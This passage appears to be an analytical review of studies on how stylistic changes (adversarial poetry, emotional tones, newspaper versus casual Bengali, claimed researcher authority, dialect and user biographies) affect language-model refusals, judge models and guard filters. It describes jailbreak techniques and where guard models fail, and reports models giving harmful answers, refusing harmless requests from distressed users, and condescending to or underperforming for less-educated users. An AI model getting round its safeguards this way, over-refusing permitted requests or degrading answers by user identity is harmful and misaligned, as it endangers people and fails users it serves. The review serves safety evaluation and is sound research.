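The rate of harmful replies depended more on a model's developer than on anything else the researchers examined. For the machine-written poems, the rate was 72.0% for DeepSeek's models and 65.8% for Google's, but 8.7% for OpenAI's and 5.2% for Anthropic's. Anthropic also had the lowest rate on the humanities benchmark, 16.7%, while Google's four models ranged from 68.4% to 81.0%.

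These averages can hide large differences between a company's models. OpenAI's average on the benchmark is about 42%, but it combines two models that only OpenAI runs, GPT-5.4 (30.2%) and GPT-5.4 Mini (22.5%), with two that anyone can download, gpt-oss-120b (55.6%) and gpt-oss-20b (59.5%). In the poetry study, Bisconti and colleagues found no general advantage for closed models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro gave harmful answers to every handwritten poem.

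The poetry study also proposes that smaller models are safer, perhaps because they fail to work out what a metaphor refers to. The GPT-5 family fits this pattern. The smallest model gave harmful answers to none of the handwritten poems, the middle model to one and the largest to two. These counts are very small, but the machine-written poems put the three models in the same order. Other families contradict the pattern. The smaller gpt-oss model gave harmful answers to machine-written poems at more than twice the rate of the larger one, and the smaller Qwen and Llama models also did worse than the larger ones in their families.

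The later studies give the idea little support. Size made no substantial difference with the stories. On the humanities benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Anthropic models, had a rate of 25.5%, compared with 15.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Haiku was also the oldest, so this comparison can't separate the effects of age and size.

### How language models judged the replies

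The poetry study produced about 60,000 replies, too many for people to read, so three language models judged them: gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. Each model labelled a reply safe or unsafe, and the reply counted as harmful if at least two chose unsafe. The researchers planned to send replies without a majority to human reviewers, but three yes-or-no votes always produce a majority, so only replies that someone had flagged as uncertain could have reached a reviewer.

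To check the judges, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the replies. Bisconti and colleagues report "strong agreement" between people and judges but give no figure. In one place they describe the human-labeled sample as 5% of all replies, but 600 is about 1%.

The judging rules count a reply as unsafe if it gives instructions or technical details, but also if it agrees to help with a harmful request, even if the answer is of little use. A vague remark about the poem's metaphors counts as safe. The labels don't measure whether an answer is correct, or how much detail it loses because the question came as a poem. The 43% is therefore the share of replies judged unsafe, and the share that would help someone cause harm could be much lower. Galisai and colleagues call StrongREJECT, a scoring method designed to catch "empty" jailbreaks, the best available evaluator, but they too used yes-or-no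 labels.

Bisconti and colleagues argue that their rates of harmful replies are probably too low. Their judges found harmful replies to 8.1% of the AILuminate prose prompts, while MLCommons had reported 20.1%. They take this gap as a sign that their judges were strict about calling a reply harmful. This is weak evidence, because MLCommons used a different evaluation system, and a low rate for prose doesn't show how often the judges mislabeled replies to verse. They also acknowledge that language models used as judges tend to label too many replies harmful, which would make the rates too high.

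The humanities benchmark has a greater risk of overcounting unsafe replies. Its judges saw only the reply and had instructions to label it unsafe when in doubt. They didn't flag everything, since the original prompts scored only 3.84% under the same rules. But a long commentary on a theological debate leaves more room for doubt than a short refusal of a plain request, so the instruction could have widened the gap between the original and rewritten prompts.

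Sorokoletova and colleagues provide the best evidence that the judges did not create the effect. They ran the AILuminate prompts, in prose and in verse, on Qwen3-14B, which was not among the original 25 models, and report that people checked all the replies. The share of harmful answers rose from 10.4% for prose to 46.9% for verse, similar to the earlier average increase.

### Withheld prompts and missing replications

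Icaro Lab has not released the poems or the stories. Bisconti told The Guardian that the prompts are easy to copy and that most of the answers are "forbidden by the Geneva convention" (*AI Safety Features Can Be Circumvented with Poetry, Research Finds*, 2025). Landymore's *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release* reports that another member of the team, Matteo Prandi, said almost anybody could write such poems. If so, keeping these poems secret offers limited protection. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the poems and their prose originals ask for the same thing, or whether the judges labelled the answers sensibly. Researchers can ask for access, which the lab grants at its discretion.

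Other groups could still roughly repeat the machine-written part of the experiment, because MLCommons publishes AILuminate prompts under an open licence, but none appears to have done so. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) mainly discusses Icaro Lab's results. All the measurements thus come from one lab, whose parent company works on AI safety and benefits from the attention.

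The lab told all nine companies about the poems before publishing. By the end of November 2025 only Anthropic had replied, saying it was reviewing the study. Nobody has published results from testing the original poems on later models, so it is unknown whether any company has fixed this weakness. The humanities benchmark includes newer models, but it uses different prompts, none of them in verse.

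### Which features of a poem matter

When the poetry study appeared, Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said in DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025) that the team did not know whether the verse, the rhyme or the metaphor was responsible for the result. Prandi thought "adversarial riddles" would have been a more accurate name. The team's general explanation was mismatched generalization, on the assumption that safety training includes little poetry.

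Sorokoletova and colleagues ran an experiment to find the responsible feature. They took 30 poems that Qwen3-14B had answered harmfully, each paired with a prose version that it had refused. They removed poetic devices from the poems, one at a time and in combinations, and added the same devices to the prose. The devices included alliteration, unusual word order, rhyme, metre, stanza form and figurative language. If a device caused the harmful answers, removing it from a poem should make the model refuse, and adding it to the prose should make the model answer.

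No device did this consistently. On average, changing one device altered the outcome in about 16% of cases. Removing the rhyme scheme turned five of the 30 harmful answers into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned seven of the 30 refusals into harmful answers. In those seven cases, the researchers had replaced openly harmful words with synonyms to make the lines rhyme, so the rhyme itself was not the cause.

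This led them to test the vocabulary directly by moving the harmful terms from the prose versions into the poems. Of everything they tried, including exchanging more neutral words, only this changed the model's behaviour consistently. The model's refusals seem to depend partly on explicit vocabulary, so they share a weakness with keyword filters even though the model uses no word list.

The researchers argue that harmful answers result from a build-up of stylistic oddities together with the loss of alarming words, and that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient. In one example, a poem still drew a harmful answer after they had removed several features of its rhythm and form, and the model refused only when almost nothing poetic was left. The evidence for the effect of removing alarming words is stronger than the evidence for the build-up, which consists largely of examples like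 this one.

Thirty pairs is also a small sample, and the study doesn't report how often the outcome changes when a rewording keeps all the poetic devices. Language models sometimes change their answer after a trivial rewording, so without this control we can't tell whether the 16% is a real effect of the devices.

### What attention patterns reveal about poems

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined the internal workings of Qwen3-14B. As a language model writes each token, it assigns every earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much information it takes from that token. Qwen3-14B computes these weights in 40 layers, each with 40 separate units called attention heads.

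The researchers recorded the model's attention during the first 50 tokens of each reply. At each step, they kept only the highest weight that any head in a layer gave to each prompt token. They then averaged these weights within each combination of three reply stages, four layer groups and six types of prompt token, such as harmful terms, figurative language and punctuation. This gave 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers for each prompt. They trained probes on these numbers to predict whether the prompt was verse or prose and whether the model's reply was harmful.

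| What the probe predicts | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Harmful or safe reply, prose prompts | 67.3% | 0.709 |
| Harmful or safe reply, verse prompts | 65.8% | 0.722 |

More complex classifiers predicted harmful replies no better than the linear probe, so the probe's simplicity probably does not explain the weak results. The researchers conclude that the model detects the literary form of a prompt, but that this has little connection with whether it refuses.

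The near-perfect score for verse is less impressive than it looks because the probe could have relied partly on length and punctuation, which a simple program can measure without reading any activations. Punctuation was the strongest clue, and the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens, so a longer prompt tends to leave less for each one.

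The study tested whether probes could predict if the model would comply with a harmful prompt. It didn't test whether they could distinguish a harmful poem from an innocent one, because all of its prompts are harmful. The low scores for harmful replies are therefore not evidence that activation monitors can't detect harmful poems. A monitor could do its job well by flagging every harmful poem, including those the model was going to refuse.

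Sorokoletova and colleagues also point out that information about safety may lie in parts of the network's computation other than attention, which they did not examine. Klerings and colleagues had found some information about harm in a model's activations even when a change of grammar stopped it from refusing. None of the Icaro Lab studies included the same comparison for poetry, which would require a collection of harmless poems on similar subjects.

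The word-choice experiments therefore explain more than the attention patterns do. They identify one change that reliably affects refusals in one 14-billion-parameter model with its optional reasoning turned off. They do not explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 refused nearly all the machine-written poems while Gemini 2.5 Pro answered two-thirds of them.

### What the results imply for separate filters

An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Bypassed by Poetic Jailbreaks, Generating Harmful Content* (2025) reports that the poems "bypassed safety filters with a 62% success rate". The poetry study itself uses the phrase loosely, but it lists as a limitation that the researchers examined only the models' direct output and did not assess filtering systems around them.

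Filters may have been running during the test. The researchers reached the models through the companies' standard APIs and left the safety settings at their defaults. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes content filters for its Gemini models with blocking thresholds that developers can adjust. Google also told The Guardian that it was updating its filters to "look past the artistic nature of content", so it does use filters, though they may not have been active in the test. If some companies did filter by default, a blocked answer would presumably have counted as safe, and part of the difference between companies could come from their filters instead of their models.

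A keyword filter on the user's prompt would probably miss many of the poems, because the rewriting tends to replace explicit terms with metaphors. It is unclear how well guard models would do. Young's results suggest that an unfamiliar framing can hide a request from them, but Xin and colleagues found that filters often stop attacks that a model would answer.

A filter on the reply has an easier task, because a dangerous answer usually has to spell out what the poem only hinted at, though some attackers make this harder by asking for the answer in metaphor too. The poetry study used three models to identify harmful answers, much as such a filter would, and also tested all three. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 85% of the handwritten poems. A model may therefore be able to recognise harm in a finished reply even after failing to refuse the request.

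This is encouraging for filters that read replies, but the studies can't establish the filters' error rates. If two judges overlooked a harmful reply, it normally counted as safe, so the miss rate is unknown. The false-positive rate is also unknown, because the tests contain no ordinary requests for poems, stories or literary analysis.

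## Everyday changes of tone: eleven emotional styles and newspaper Bengali

Many people write to chatbots when they are frightened or angry. Researchers have run two studies on whether such ordinary variation in tone affects what chatbots refuse. In the first, they wrote harmful requests in eleven emotional tones. In the second, they compared newspaper Bengali with the casual Bengali of text messages and ran two guard models on the same material.

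### Eleven emotional tones

In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) took 512 harmful requests from three public collections: 200 from HarmBench and 156 each from MultiJail and JailbreakHub. They used two methods to produce versions of every request in eleven emotional tones. The first added a fixed sentence to the unchanged request, such as one about feeling nervous. The second used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to rewrite the whole request in the chosen tone. They sent the results to 16 models, and GPT-4.1 judged whether each reply was ethical.

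The reported rate of harmful answers rose by up to 57 percentage points. On HarmBench, Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 7.0% of the original requests and 64.5% of the rewritten ones. The average for all 16 models rose from 10.4% to 19.8% with the fixed sentences and to 36.1% with the rewrites.

These rates almost certainly count a request as successful if any of its eleven versions gets a harmful answer. Panda and Rai do not say so directly, but no single tone succeeded more than 13.8% of the time on HarmBench, so an average over tones could not reach 36.1%. Every model's HarmBench rate is also a multiple of 0.5%, which fits a count of 200 requests. Rates calculated over 2,200 replies could fall between those multiples.

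The rates for single tones look very different:

| Tone | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original request | 10.4% | 4.9% | 32.1% |
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Compassionate | 12.2% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
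| Angry | 4.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

On HarmBench, only curiosity, fear and compassion did better than the original wording, and by less than four points. Anger and threats more than halved the success rate. On JailbreakHub, every tone did much worse than the original. That collection contains jailbreak prompts that people had shared online, and GPT-4.1 had instructions to keep its versions short, so the rewriting may have removed the tricks that made the originals work. (Panda and Rai do not say whether the single-tone rates come from the fixed sentences, the rewrites or both.)

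Tone still matters because it changes which requests succeed. In the curious tone, 9.0 of the 13.8 points on HarmBench come from requests that had failed in their original wording. The other 4.8 points come from requests that succeeded in both wordings. The original wording scored 10.4, so most of the requests that had worked before now failed. If each rewording gains some requests and loses others, eleven attempts will succeed far more often than one, whatever the tone.

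A fair comparison would therefore give the original request eleven attempts too, perhaps as eleven unemotional paraphrases. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise to 36.1% comes from emotion and how much from repeated rewording. The higher figure is relevant to an attacker who tries every tone, but the rates in the table are a better guide for someone who writes once in a single tone.

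The effect of model size on this weakness depends on the model family, although Panda and Rai describe the weakness as resistant to scaling. Among Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the any-tone rate on HarmBench fell from 74.0% for the smallest to 7.0% for the largest. Among Meta's Llama models, it rose from 19.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model to 63.0% for one with 70 billion.

The judge, GPT-4.1, is a smaller concern. Two people labelled 400 replies, and GPT-4.1 disagreed with them on 7.5%, mostly by missing harmful ones. But all 400 were replies to original requests, so nobody checked whether GPT-4.1 judges replies to emotional requests equally well.

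### Distress that makes models more cautious

Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite effect in *EmoRSS*, using a simpler design. They put a statement of distress before each request, harmless or harmful, and left the request itself unchanged. Qwen3-8B failed to give a useful answer to 5.7% of the harmless requests in neutral form and 22.9% with the distress added. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from 18.2% to 21.4%. In one example, the model comforts the user and ignores the question. Both models answered almost none of the harmful requests, with or without distress.

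The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Miao and colleagues tried each request only once, without rewriting it. But their results suggest that fear by itself does little to make these two models give harmful answers, and that it mainly disadvantages frightened people who ask innocent questions.

Miao and colleagues also looked for the effect in the models' activations. They trained a probe to separate requests that a model refuses from those it answers, then measured how far distress moved each request along the probe's direction. Harmless requests moved towards refusal by 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, while harmful ones hardly moved. The shift is small, but an activation monitor built on this direction would score harmless requests from frightened users as slightly more suspicious than the same requests from calm ones.

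### Rewriting requests in a neutral tone first

Panda and Rai propose style neutralization as a defence. A second model, again GPT-4.1, rewrites each request in a neutral tone before the chatbot receives it. For Llama 3.2 3B on HarmBench, this reduced the success rate from 64.5% to 21.0%, which is still three times the 7.0% for the original wording. The average for all 16 models fell from 36.1% to 11.0%.

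Panda and Rai treat the drop as causal evidence that style drives the attacks, but they don't say whether they tested one neutral version of each request or one for each tone. If they tested only one, they compared a single attempt with eleven, and much of the drop would occur even if neutralization did nothing. In that case, we would expect an average close to the 10.4% for a single attempt with the original wording, and the average was 11.0%.

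The second problem is that neutral rewriting removes more than tone. The original JailbreakHub prompts, which had no added emotion, succeeded 32.1% of the time, while their neutral versions succeeded only 5.7% of the time. This helps security, but it shows that GPT-4.1 changes a prompt's substance or structure as well as its tone.

Rewriting requests in a neutral tone could harm ordinary users, and Panda and Rai didn't test it on harmless requests. Fear or despair in a question about medication may be the only sign that the person is at risk, and a chatbot that receives only the neutral version can't respond to that sign. An operator could avoid this by sending the neutral version to a filter and the original to the chatbot, but nobody has tested that arrangement here.

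Panda and Rai don't report how much computation their method takes either. A language model must rewrite every message, harmful or not, before the chatbot can begin its answer. For the smallest chatbots in the test, the rewriting would probably take more computation than the reply.

### Newspaper Bengali and casual Bengali

Bengali, also called Bangla, has a formal written register that is very different from everyday speech. Islam, Lia and colleagues (2026), in *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, used this difference to build BanglaSafe, a test with 879 prompts about 17 kinds of harm in Bangladesh, such as dowry violence, informal money laundering and fraud through mobile payments. The prompts cover five conditions: direct English, English from someone claiming to be a researcher, newspaper Bengali, casual Bengali mixed with English, and the official Bengali of government reports.

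They sent every prompt to 18 models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the 15,822 replies into four groups: refusals, replies that discuss only law and policy, partly harmful replies and fully harmful replies. Partly harmful replies name tactics, organisations or sources of supply. Fully harmful replies give details that someone could use directly, such as doses, prices, scripts or steps.

| Condition | Partly or fully harmful | Fully harmful |
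|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 50.4% | 18.7% |
| English, supposed researcher | 53.4% | 20.8% |
| Newspaper Bengali | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Casual Bengali | 45.8% | 7.7% |
| Official Bengali | 55.7% | 14.0% |

Islam and colleagues compared matched prompts and found that models gave partly or fully harmful answers 17.0 percentage points more often to newspaper Bengali than to casual Bengali. The rate was higher for newspaper Bengali in 17 of the 18 models. The exception, a one-billion-parameter model, gave few harmful answers to either style. The gap was 34.9 points for Qwen3-30B and 3.3 points for xAI's Grok 4.3.

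Switching from direct English to newspaper Bengali raised the rate by 13.0 points on average, but models differed widely. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 14.5% to 87.9%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 87.9% to 77.0%. The supposed researcher raised the English rate by only 2.9 points on average, with large increases for some models and large decreases for others.

### Why newspaper Bengali produces fewer instructions

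Harmful answers overall are more common in newspaper Bengali than in direct English, but fully harmful answers are less common (13.5% versus 18.7%). Islam and colleagues attribute this to models answering newspaper prompts with investigative articles, which describe how a crime works without giving instructions for committing it.

To check this, one of the researchers read 200 harmful or partly harmful replies to newspaper prompts. In 194 of them (97%), the model had written in newspaper format, with invented bylines from real papers, section headings, expert quotations and a list of sources. The harmful information appeared inside the article, often under a heading about how the scheme operated. These replies came from the five models and five kinds of harm with the highest success rates, so the percentage is probably too high for the models as a group.

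The newspaper format explains why so many answers are partly harmful, but it can't fully explain why so few contain instructions. All three Bengali conditions have lower rates of fully harmful answers than both English ones. Among answers that were at least partly harmful, 37% were fully harmful in direct English, compared with 21% in newspaper Bengali and 17% in casual Bengali. Casual prompts don't ask for an article, so something else must make Bengali answers less specific. Models may know fewer practical details in Bengali, or the judge may be worse at recognising them.

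The judging rules also affect the result. Under one rule, an article with named tactics under its section headings counts as partly harmful, not as policy discussion. The rule is defensible, but it applies to exactly the format that newspaper prompts produce. Two native speakers sorted 300 replies into the four groups and often disagreed about where a reply belonged. The fully harmful rates depend less on this rule, and they differ by 5.8 points between newspaper and casual Bengali (13.5% against 7.7%).

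### Purpose, missing controls and the use of Claude

Islam and colleagues attribute the 17-point gap to writing style alone, but their two Bengali conditions also differ in framing. The newspaper prompts present the request as reporting, while the casual ones present it as a plea to a friend or a personal emergency. In one example, Grok 4.3 refuses the casual version but answers the newspaper version because it treats the user's goal as raising awareness. A stated purpose could produce that difference regardless of writing style.

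A better test would vary the two factors independently, with a journalist who writes casually and a friend who writes formally. The closest evidence comes from Chinese. *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) found that harmful requests succeeded at most 8% of the time when they were simply translated into Cantonese, Shanghainese or classical Chinese. This suggests that an unusual variety of language has little effect without a change of framing, although the models and languages differ from those in BanglaSafe.

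BanglaSafe contains no harmless prompts, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge. This matters more than usual because real journalists ask how trafficking rings recruit people, and many BanglaSafe cases come from published news. Some partly harmful answers may contain no more than a newspaper would print. Without a set of legitimate reporting requests, nobody can say how many such requests a stricter model would refuse.

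Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 570 of the 879 prompts, which native speakers then reviewed, and it also judged all the replies. Claude's prompts succeeded 56.9% of the time and the human-written ones 47.6%. Islam and colleagues do not report the gap between newspaper and casual Bengali for the human-written prompts alone, which would be the most useful check. They repeated the judging with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gave an overall success rate of 50.0% instead of 53.6% and nearly the same ranking of models. The choice of judge is therefore a minor problem, but the origin of the prompts may still bias the results.

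Islam and colleagues also searched twelve English safety datasets with 80,587 prompts for 20 terms linked to harm in Bangladesh, and found one match. The datasets mention methamphetamine 290 times but never *yaba*, the local name for pills that contain it. This gap may help explain why models answer Bengali requests at all. It can't explain the difference in results between the newspaper and casual prompts, because both use the same local terms. Several of the datasets are public tests, so they are a poor guide to what companies use in training.

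### How far guard models agree with the judge

Islam and colleagues then asked whether two guard models would identify the same harmful replies as their judge. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters because two judges who each flag 5% of texts at random will agree on 90.5% of them, nearly always because neither flagged the text.

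OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had a kappa of 0.667 with the judge, about the same as the judge's agreement with one of the native speakers (0.666). Meta's Llama Guard 4 had a kappa of 0.014. Islam and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from Llama Guard 4's stricter threshold for harm, because it flagged 15.4% of the replies, close to the share that the judge called fully harmful.

Even with equal shares, the two may have flagged different replies. The published rates allow an estimate of what kappa would be if only the threshold differed. The table assumes 10,000 replies, of which the judge calls 53.6% at least partly harmful and Llama Guard 4 flags 15.4%.

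| Llama Guard 4's flags | Both say unsafe | Both say safe | Total agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 825 | 3,925 | 4,750 | 0 |
| Actual result (estimate) | 862 | 3,962 | 4,824 | 0.014 |
| Only replies the judge calls unsafe | 1,540 | 4,640 | 6,180 | 0.27 |

If Llama Guard 4 differed from the judge only in having a stricter threshold, kappa would be about 0.27. Its actual performance is almost the same as random flagging. About 56% of the replies it flagged were harmful by the judge's standard, compared with 53.6% of all replies. Lowering its threshold would therefore catch more harmful replies mainly by flagging more replies overall, harmful or not, unless its underlying scores are much better than its labels.

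The results for each condition point the same way:

| Condition | Llama Guard 4, requests flagged | Llama Guard 4, replies flagged | gpt-oss-safeguard, requests flagged | gpt-oss-safeguard, replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct English | 92.5% | 18.9% | 99.4% | 54.0% |
| English, supposed researcher | 51.5% | 3.3% | 90.2% | 59.9% |
| Newspaper Bengali | 96.6% | 22.4% | 90.1% | 74.4% |
| Casual Bengali | 88.9% | 20.1% | 82.5% | 53.3% |
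| Official Bengali | 75.7% | 11.2% | 83.9% | 69.4% |

The judge found the most fully harmful replies in the supposed researcher's condition (20.8%), where Llama Guard 4 flagged the fewest replies (3.3%). Even if all its flags there were correct, Llama Guard 4 would have missed about five in six of the fully harmful replies. In casual Bengali, it flagged 20.1% of replies, although the judge called only 7.7% fully harmful. By contrast, the five conditions rank in the same order by gpt-oss-safeguard's rates as by the judge's combined rates for partly and fully harmful replies.

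Language may partly explain Llama Guard 4's poor results. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the model supports the same languages as Llama Guard 3, and the documentation page *Llama Guard* lists eight, including Hindi but not Bengali. But the model's worst results were in English, so the supposed researcher's professional framing must matter too.

The high score for gpt-oss-safeguard also calls for some caution. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that applies whatever written policy a developer supplies, and Islam and colleagues do not say which policy they gave it. If that policy resembled the judge's rules, some of the model's agreement with the judge comes from shared instructions.

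### Guard models as filters on Bengali requests

Both guard models did much better on the requests than on the replies. Newspaper Bengali worked best against the chatbots, yet Llama Guard 4 flagged 96.6% of those requests, more than in any other condition. An input filter could therefore have stopped most of the requests that the chatbots answered. Only the two conditions with claimed authority support Islam and colleagues' conclusion that the framings that work best on chatbots also weaken the guard.

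These catch rates would be less impressive if the guard models also flagged harmless Bengali about crime, and BanglaSafe can't show whether they do. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) tested three other guard models on 2,049 prompts, including harmless ones. In Bengali script, Llama Guard 3 missed 57.3% of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 1.0% of the harmless ones. PolyGuard missed 32.7% and wrongly flagged 2.3%, while IndicGuard, a model for Indian languages, missed 30.3% and wrongly flagged 10.6%. The unsafe prompts include insults and other offensive remarks that request nothing dangerous. For the most severe requests, the three models' miss rates were 36.5%, 16.2% and 16.4%, respectively.

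Kabir and colleagues also estimated how much putting a filter in front of a chatbot helps. Without a filter, six chatbots complied with an average of 35.8% of harmful requests in Bengali script. Llama Guard 3 reduced this to 27.5%, PolyGuard to 19.6% and IndicGuard to 16.5%. But PolyGuard and IndicGuard also blocked more than 60% of the merely offensive prompts, which chatbots should answer under the researchers' own rules.

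Kabir and colleagues' own classifier, a small model with 237 million parameters trained on Bengali prompts, missed at most 1% of the unsafe prompts. A strong result is plausible for a specialised classifier, since OpenAI acknowledges in its *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still beat its model. But Kabir and colleagues tested their classifier on new prompts from the same six sources as its training data. Of the 698 harmless test prompts, 576 are customer complaints about products, all produced from a small set of templates, so a classifier could do well by learning to recognise a complaint about a faulty purchase. The test also includes no journalists with legitimate questions about crime.

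## Who seems to be asking: dialect, claimed authority and user identity

A language model can treat the same content differently depending on who seems to have written it. The difference can appear in how the model rates the writer, for example as a job applicant, or in how much help it gives. Researchers can test both by keeping the content fixed and changing only the dialect or a sentence about the user. This isolates the cause better than the tests of poems and newspaper Bengali, where style and framing changed together.

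### The same statement in two dialects

Psychologists developed the matched-guise test around 1960 to study prejudice about speech. Listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and judge the speakers' character. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted the test to language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

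The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and measured the probability of next words like "intelligent" or "lazy". The prompts never mention race, so any difference between paired versions comes from the dialect.

In tests of twelve versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook and guard, and Standard American English with jobs such as professor and economist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models chose conviction for 68.7% of the African American English texts and 62.1% of the Standard American English texts. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the African American English texts and 22.8% of the Standard American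 English texts.

These percentages are a poor guide to what a model would do with a real case file, because the texts had nothing to do with a crime. They also combine the translated pairs with unrelated tweets, which differ in topic as well as dialect, although the researchers found consistent results for both. Ten of the twelve model versions belong to the older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 families.

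Training with human feedback didn't remove the prejudice. When the prompt named African Americans, GPT-3.5, which had such training, described them much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative as GPT-3's.

### Repetitions on newer models

For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), Petter Törnberg repeated the comparison on 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. He asked the models yes-or-no questions about 35 short texts in both dialects.

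| Judgement | Change in "yes" answers for African American English | Models with a change in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −77.4 points | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −68.8 points | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −30.5 points | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −17.9 points | 16 of 19 |
| Angry | +15.3 points | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic | +9.1 points | 18 of 19 |

The largest gap, in professional tone, is the easiest to defend because professional tone is partly a matter of register. The hireability gap is harder to defend, but it is based on only 15 texts, and Törnberg created the dialect versions by applying features from a list. If those versions contain more dialect features than people normally use, the measured gaps are probably too large, because Hofmann and colleagues found that more features produce stronger stereotypes.

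Törnberg also tested names. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, by 3.1 points on average. He suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias auditors usually look for. An auditor who tested only names would conclude that the models favour Black applicants.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that three models showed less dialect bias when they rated one tweet at a time than when they saw both dialect versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, seeing both versions increased the gaps by 52% on average. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase, but hiring tools that rank candidates against each other may still be more biased than tests of single texts suggest.

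The evidence is weaker for other dialects. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on how they describe tenants, neighbours and roommates. For each adjective, they calculated

q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | Standard American English)

averaged over the tokens in the adjective. For Nigerian Pidgin, the average q for negative words about tenants was 0.181, which makes such a word about 20% more likely, since e^0.181 ≈ 1.20. However, positive words about tenants also became more likely, and so did both "loud" and "quiet" for roommates. The scores also shifted nearly as much when the researchers replaced the dialect with a trivial difference, such as liking red or blue. The models may simply be less predictable when they read Pidgin. The case for prejudice is better for African American English, where negative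 words became more likely and positive ones less likely.

### Why a filter finds nothing wrong with a single verdict

In these tests, the model's answer is a word such as "convicted" or "cook", or a number on a scale. It contains no slur or insult, and it could be reasonable for some people. At the rates Hofmann and colleagues report, a model would convict 687 of 1,000 speakers of African American English and 621 of 1,000 speakers of Standard American English. Nothing in the output distinguishes the 66 extra convictions from the other 621.

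An exchange classifier would also process the defendant's statement, but a single exchange doesn't show what verdict the model would have given if the statement had been in another dialect. To find out, someone has to run the same case in both dialects. Developers can do this with paired texts before releasing a model. Doing it for every live decision would require a second answer and a reliable translation, and a translation mistake could itself change the verdict.

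Using another language model as the filter might add to the problem, since 18 of Törnberg's 19 models called the dialect texts toxic more often. (Older toxicity classifiers have the same bias.)

An activation monitor might do better in principle. Abdullah and Orji cite experiments by Himelstein and colleagues in which demographic preferences were separable in a model's hidden layers before it produced any output. None of the dialect studies built such a monitor, which would have to detect that dialect was influencing the decision, not merely that the model had recognised it.

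### Worse answers for users who seem less educated

Who the user appears to be can also affect how well a model answers an ordinary question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed a short biography of the user before 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 science questions. The multiple-choice questions stayed the same, while the biographies varied in education, English fluency and country of origin.

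GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all gave fewer correct answers to the misconception questions when the user seemed less educated or was not a native speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native speakers, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers read Claude's refusals to less educated users and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of them. In some, Claude imitated broken English.

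A filter on replies could catch open mockery. It would have more trouble with a wrong answer to a science question, which looks like any other mistake, and would normally classify a polite refusal as safe.

These models are now old, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, which matters because language models tend to exaggerate. People also rarely introduce themselves this way before asking a science question. But Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that ChatGPT's memory feature stores details about users, so a model may receive a similar description without the user typing one.

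More recently, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, produced 190,911 variants of real users' writing requests at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The models mirrored the prompts' vocabulary and rhetoric but not their spelling mistakes, and the least fluent prompts got substantially worse responses than the most fluent ones. This difference need not involve a judgement about the user, because a less fluent request may also be less clear, and a model that matches its user's style will write less polished text in reply to a less polished prompt.

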